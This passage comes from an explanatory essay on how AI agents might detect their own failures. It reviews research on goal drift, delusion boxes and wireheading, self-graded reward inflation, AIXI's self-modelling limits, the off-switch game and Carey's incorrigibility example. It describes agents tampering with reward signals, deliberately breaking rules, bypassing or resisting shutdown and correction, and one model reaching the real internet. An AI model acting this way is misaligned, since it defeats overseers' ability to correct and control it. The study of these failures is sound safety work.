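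The intended goal can also change while the agent's standard stays the same. In a further test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the original instructions after 15 rounds, changing the agent's goal from maximising profits to cutting emissions, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that doesn't reason at length before answering consistently kept to the old goal. These agents had an outdated standard, much as the warehouse robot had an outdated map, so persistence made them less aligned.

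An agent may also knowingly abandon an instruction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and placed arguments against it in the code comments. In one test, the rule was to skip a repeated security check to save time, and the comments contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks. A second model reviewed the agent's work and classified all the violations at that point as deliberate. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the agent showed no such drift.

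In this case the agent readily noticed that it was breaking a rule but put security first, and many programmers might approve. But anyone who can edit the code could exploit this by inventing a security concern. The study covered only three pairs of values, in small programs with somewhat contrived rules. The other two models showed little drift in this test.

To detect drift, a designer has to decide what counts as drift. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), there is no established way to distinguish it from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives. The monitor can also drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents in which one verifies the others' answers. The verifier may reject answers that already meet the team's goal, because its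 role is to let through only answers beyond doubt.

### When the agent controls the signal

Suppose the warehouse robot holds a photograph of a full battery shelf in front of its camera. From then on, every check of the shelf succeeds. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the world, and the agent can program it to change anything it observes. At first, the box passes everything through unaltered. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of highly intelligent agent would use it:

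| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Gives itself the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
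| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, they calculated how sure it must be that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the average reward it could earn honestly if the box does exist, with 1 as the maximum. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The first is larger when

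P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that could earn 0.6 honestly will therefore use the box by the time it is 71% sure the box exists. An agent that could earn 0.9 honestly may wait until it is 91% sure.

When the reinforcement-learning agent uses the box, it needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the box to replace their observations, so they no longer see the world. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because observations it has made up can't teach it anything about the world outside. However, a robot that wanted only knowledge would have no particular reason to deliver batteries.

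Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can alter the agent's program. Under certain conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it must stay intact to keep giving itself the reward. Such an agent would have good reason to watch for threats, including people who wanted to repair it. These arguments concern ideal agents that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau present most of them as less rigorous than formal proofs.

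*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) later reported a similar result from a small experiment. The experiment trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

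When the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, set its own reward for writing summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an outside reward. The model had learned to give itself high grades instead of writing better summaries. Taking away its control of the reward reduced the gap between grade and quality from about 0.92 to 0.55, so much of the overconfidence remained even when high grades no longer raised its reward. The gap was smaller on tasks where answers were clearly right or wrong. On simple arithmetic, the other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right.

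These models had very little to manipulate, and larger models might behave differently. But the experiment suggests that giving an agent the job of detecting its own failures can make detection worse if training also rewards the agent for finding none.

Something other than the agent can also corrupt the signal. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a game with two buttons, one of which earns a point. A scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds, the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started lying, and both explanations predict the same reports forever. Everitt and colleagues had already proved that more experience can't settle such a case without a further assumption or source of information.

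Nik Khah gave language models one independently verified result, which was enough to show whether the scorekeeper was honest. Qwen2.5-72B caught a lying scorekeeper every time, but it also accused an honest one of lying in 38% of cases in which nothing had changed. It made no mistakes when the prompt stated the answer outright. An agent that wrongly accuses an honest scorekeeper would distrust a correct error signal and might go on following its old belief. The models tested were fairly old and had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

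### Better monitoring for better or worse

If an agent's goal is wrong, noticing more of its failures makes it better at achieving that wrong goal. Suppose the warehouse robot gets a box to its target in 60% of attempts. If it never notices a dropped box, 60 boxes out of 100 reach the target. If it notices every drop and makes up to three attempts per box, about 94 do. The 34 extra boxes go to the battery shelf if the robot has the right goal, but to the scrapyard if its goal is to fill whatever stands at the end of aisle 2.

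Whether better monitoring is worth having then depends on how likely the goal is to be right and how bad the wrong outcome is. If losing a box is as bad as delivering one is good, better monitoring helps on average as long as the goal is more likely to be right than wrong. If losing a box is ten times as bad, it helps on average only if the chance of a wrong goal is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The outcome could be far worse than lost boxes. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a very advanced agent with the wrong goal might stop people from shutting it down. Menon and colleagues have a similar worry about agents that resist drift. They argue that deceptive agents are less dangerous at present because they can't hold on to a goal through a long task. An agent that resists drift would lack this limit. It might also resist correction, because if it guards its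 goal against every disturbance, it may treat an operator's attempt to change the goal as another disturbance.

An agent with the right goal still needs to notice its failures, as the robot with the old map shows. A CoinRun agent whose goal was the coin would have to see where the coin was. Whatever the robot's goal, its three attempts per box help only if it can tell a dropped box from a delivered one.

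If full failure awareness includes noticing that one's own goal is wrong, the agent needs evidence of what people intended. The CoinRun agents got this evidence during training from the levels where the coin had been moved. A robot at work could get it by asking a clerk whether the batteries belong on this rack.

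## Can an agent tell that its own judgement is faulty?

An agent uses its judgement to check its beliefs, its plans and sometimes its goals. If that judgement is faulty, the agent has to use the same faulty judgement to look for the fault. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help, as AIXI illustrates. AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a standard for general intelligence. No computer could run it, but it is defined precisely enough for researchers to prove things about what it would do.

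### A perfect learner with a blind spot

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Each hypothesis ν is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns what the agent observes, including its reward. AIXI combines all their predictions:

ξ(observations | actions) = Σ w_ν · ν(observations | actions)

The starting weight w_ν halves with each extra bit of program length, so simpler explanations start with more weight. A program 3 bits longer than another starts with an eighth of its weight. If the longer program correctly predicts every reading with certainty, while the shorter one gives each reading a probability of 50%, their weights are equal after three readings, and after five the longer program has four times the weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Any program that describes the battery shelf moving has some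 weight from the start, so AIXI never rules out in advance that the shelf will move.

AIXI's formula does not represent AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, and nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. In the anvil problem, engineers run something close to AIXI on a computer in the warehouse, with an anvil hanging above it. AIXI might drop the anvil on the computer to see what happens. Its hypotheses include worlds where the reward falls to zero after the anvil drops, but none where the anvil crushes the computer weighing the hypotheses. Some of its hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, but Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that such a program predicts the end of everything,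 not a world that continues without AIXI.

AIXI also faces a mathematical obstacle. Its hypotheses are all computer programs, and no computer program can perform AIXI's calculations, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI.

Less dramatic damage causes a similar problem. If a loose wire in the gripper sometimes turns "hold" into "drop", AIXI can learn this because it chose "hold" and saw the box fall. But if the loose wire is in the part that makes the choice, AIXI records that it chose "drop" and the box fell, as its hypotheses predicted. Those hypotheses don't predict AIXI's own actions, so it can't treat an odd choice as evidence of a fault.

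### Could AIXI learn to protect itself?

Readers of Bensinger's essay suggested ways that AIXI might learn to avoid being destroyed. One imagined it running on machines in different places that share their data. Each time a machine was destroyed, AIXI would lose the ability to see and act in that place. That loss could be enough to teach it to protect the machines, even without any hypothesis that they are part of it. But it would never have observed the loss of the last machine, so it would have to generalise correctly from the others. Another reader suggested letting copies of an AIXI-like agent watch an anvil fall on one of them. A third objected that the surviving copies would keep receiving observations, so they would treat the destruction as just another event.

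People could also steer AIXI with rewards. If its reward fell whenever it lifted something heavy over its computer, it would learn to stop, much as pain teaches people to protect their bodies. One parent pointed out that children also make mistakes like the anvil one, and survive because adults watch them. Bensinger accepted that a better design might not be enough for safety. Bensinger thought the question was whether AIXI would ever grow out of the mistake, and said the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually formed a concept of death.

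These replies are plausible for dangers that give some warning or that people foresee. An agent cannot learn from an unforeseen danger that destroys it on the first attempt. When people supply the rewards, they also do the detecting, and an agent that maximises reward may try to take over the reward signal, as the delusion box showed.

### Putting the agent into its own model

An obvious fix is to make the agent predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses gain weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as the environment's responses, and a hypothesis can predict one well and the other badly.

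Suppose an environment repeats each action, 0 or 1, back to the agent. One hypothesis includes this rule but treats the agent's actions as coin tosses, so it gives each round a probability of 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. Another correctly predicts every action with certainty but gives the right response a probability of only 0.6, so it gives each round 1 · 0.6 = 0.6. The second hypothesis gains weight relative to the first, although it is worse at predicting the environment.

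Joint AIXI also has hypotheses that predict both well, as long as some program could generate the actions. Wyeth and Hutter show that for certain sequences of actions that no program could generate, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the repeating rule. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem in the same environment. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats joint AIXI as an illustration of what can go wrong rather than a proposed solution.

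Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some hypotheses allow the history to end. They can be rescaled to add up to 1. For example, if joint AIXI gives the right response 0.5 and the wrong one 0.1, the total is 0.6, and rescaling gives 0.83 and 0.17. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this rescaling, joint AIXI learns to predict any environment that follows fixed, computable rules, whatever the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments involving chance. The rescaling also removes the possibility that the history ends, which is the closest these hypotheses come to including the agent's own destruction.

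Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses can use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would create a paradox. This makes the agent the same kind of thing as its environment, and it can appear in its own hypotheses. But it still needs unlimited computing power, and it isn't clear how it would handle improvements to itself.

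### Too small to model oneself

Real agents are much smaller than the world they act in. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems this causes, points out that a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent. If the warehouse robot has 64 gigabytes of memory, an exact copy of the memory's contents would fill all 64 and leave no room for a model of the aisles.

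An agent in this position has to work with simplified hypotheses, and the truth may not be among them. Its beliefs can then swing back and forth forever. Suppose the robot's camera misreads half of all labels, but the robot considers only error rates of 40% and 60%. Each time it finds out whether a reading was right, the odds shift by a factor of 1.5 in one direction or the other. After 100 readings, a typical difference between the number of errors and correct readings is 10, which gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of one of the wrong hypotheses. Later readings may swing the odds just as far the other way. The robot could discover the problem by comparing its actual error rate with both predictions, but updating the odds would never reveal it.

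Knowing too much about oneself can also cause errors. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own program and has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to, and acts on what it finds. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It would take the $5, and the statement would be true, because in formal logic an "if" sentence counts as true when its condition (here, taking the $10) is false. According to Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. So an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

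The agent gets the $5 it predicted, so it has no sign of a mistake, and thinking for longer doesn't help. It could learn more by occasionally trying each option at random. That is reasonable when the other option is a $10 bill, but not when it could destroy the agent, such as dropping an anvil on itself.

### Allowing for a fault one cannot find

An agent that can't find fault with its judgement can still allow that it might be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such an agent should let a person overrule it. In the game, a robot wants to do what is valuable to a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

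Suppose the robot is considering whether to send a rack of boxes for scrap. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the staff want this, in which case the action is worth 10, and a 0.4 probability that they still need the boxes, in which case it is worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2

If it waits for a person who always decides correctly, the expected value is

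0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6

The robot does better by waiting, even though it has found no mistake in its reasoning and thinks the action is probably right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person to decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

People make mistakes too. If the person wrongly vetoes good actions and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate e, waiting is worth

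0.6 · (1 − e) · 10 − 0.4 · e · 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. In general, when the robot thinks an action is more likely right than wrong, it should wait if the person is less likely to be mistaken than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

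An overconfident robot will overrule people it should listen to. If it puts the probability at 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.6, it will bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, even though waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time would be worth 5.5 and acting at once only 2. Real models can be this badly calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues' overconfident Gemini forecaster gave an average forecast of 77%, and a robot with that confidence in this game would bypass any reviewer who was wrong more than 23% of the time.

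A robot that is wrongly certain the action is worth 10 expects to gain nothing by waiting for the approval of a person who always judges correctly, and to lose by waiting for anyone else's. Even if the action is really worth −10, the robot sees no reason to wait for someone who could stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns about a person's preferences from their signals. If the person doesn't always reason correctly, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

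Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions available. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what is valuable only from the person's decision. With another source of information, it might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

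### Being uncertain about the wrong thing

A robot's uncertainty helps only if it covers the fault the robot actually has. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed this for robots that learn what people value from their instructions, which is the general approach behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on the person's preferences, which are equally likely to be of type 0 or type 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has written a plus sign where there should be a minus:

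| Value of the risky action | Type 0 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In reality, 2 − 52 · type | 2 | −50 |
| According to the faulty robot, 2 + 52 · type | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot is uncertain about the person's type and treats instructions as evidence of that type. But the risky action looks better to it than the safe one for both types, so no instruction can change its choice, even one to shut down. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the person is of type 1, and each of these cases loses 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points that anyone can gain from the game at best.

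This doesn't contradict the result about the off switch, which assumes that the robot draws correct conclusions from the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the study of faulty models for later work. But an off switch is mainly for cases where other precautions have failed, and a robot with a wrong model is one such case. The designers would have to anticipate every important fault and make the robot uncertain about it, which Carey argues would take extreme precision and foresight.

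A self-test can have the same weakness. Carey considers a robot that obeys a person for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts the person's choices. If the predictions are poor, it keeps deferring. But suppose the warehouse robot records both "put the box on the battery shelf" and "put the box on the damaged-goods rack" as "unload". During the trial, it predicts "unload" for every choice the clerk makes and is always right. After the trial, it may unload every box onto the rack. The robot passed its own test because the test uses the same faulty categories as the rest of its reasoning.

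Programmers could instead make the robot obey any shutdown command, whatever its calculations recommend. In Carey's game, a person could then order the safe action and shut down any robot that chose the risky one. This would earn 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can achieve its goal by a route where the shutdown command doesn't reach it, it will. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large, working robots shut down too. If the reward only makes up for what the robot loses by shutting down, even a slight advantage in avoiding the command can lead the robot to avoid it.

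Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when the rest of the robot's program is badly wrong. The robot must also have no reason to remove it. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design. The module would serve as an external check on the robot's judgement because it wouldn't rely on that judgement to work.

### Asking for help on unfamiliar ground

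An agent that doesn't recognise its mistakes might still avoid disaster if it can tell when a situation is new to it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, in each round, sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, defined as irreparable harm. The agent never sees this payoff, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Small risks add up over many rounds, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe.

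Plaut, Zhu and Russell first prove that having a mentor is not always enough to prevent catastrophe. If the agent asks the mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds, in some environments it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own correct action, and learning it doesn't help the agent in any other section. A wrong action brings at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that guesses for a million rounds and is wrong half the time has about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe.

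Their positive result needs two main assumptions. The first is local generalisation, which means that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, using the mentor's action for x′ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L · (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. The example with 10,000 sections already satisfies this, so they also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough for an agent to learn when no mistake is catastrophic.

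The agent scores the candidate policies using the mentor's answers to occasional random questions. Before following the policy it picks, it checks its records for a similar situation where the mentor took the action that policy recommends. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the comparison limits the harm each mistake can do. Suppose clerks have told the warehouse robot to unload at racks labelled "batteries". When it reads "damaged goods" at the end of aisle 2, it finds no similar case and calls a clerk, without needing to work out that its map is wrong.

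As the number of rounds grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. This guarantee depends on the mentor's caution, since an agent with a reckless mentor learns to be about as reckless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn a high reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in a world where some actions can't be undone. In one example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing reveals which is which, and the agent can't safely find out by trying them.

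Some earlier methods compare an agent with the best anyone could do from its current position, so an agent that had chosen badly would still count as a success afterwards. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but makes their own choices. They prove that the average gap in reward between the two and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero.

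It may approach zero very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, their limit on the number of questions in T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring the other factors in the limit, the share of a million steps spent asking would be:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

An initial set of examples might reduce this considerably. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because some of its calculations take too long. The algorithm also needs to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, and nobody knows how to build a detector that reliably recognises unfamiliar situations. Mythos 5 needed such a detector when it reached the real internet.

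Other researchers have varied the rule for when an agent should hold back. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor, and its agent abstains when a situation is so unfamiliar that a mistake might be catastrophic. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a mentor when the best result it expects falls below a threshold. Over time, it does about as well as its best mentor on nearly all steps. But the handover depends on the agent's own expectations, so an agent that wrongly expected to do well would presumably keep control even when it needed help.

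Asking for help in unfamiliar situations also doesn't protect against a change that leaves a situation looking the same. Plaut and colleagues assume the mentor's policy stays fixed. If staff started using the rack in aisle 2 for scrap but left its "batteries" label on, the robot would find a matching case in its records and unload without asking.
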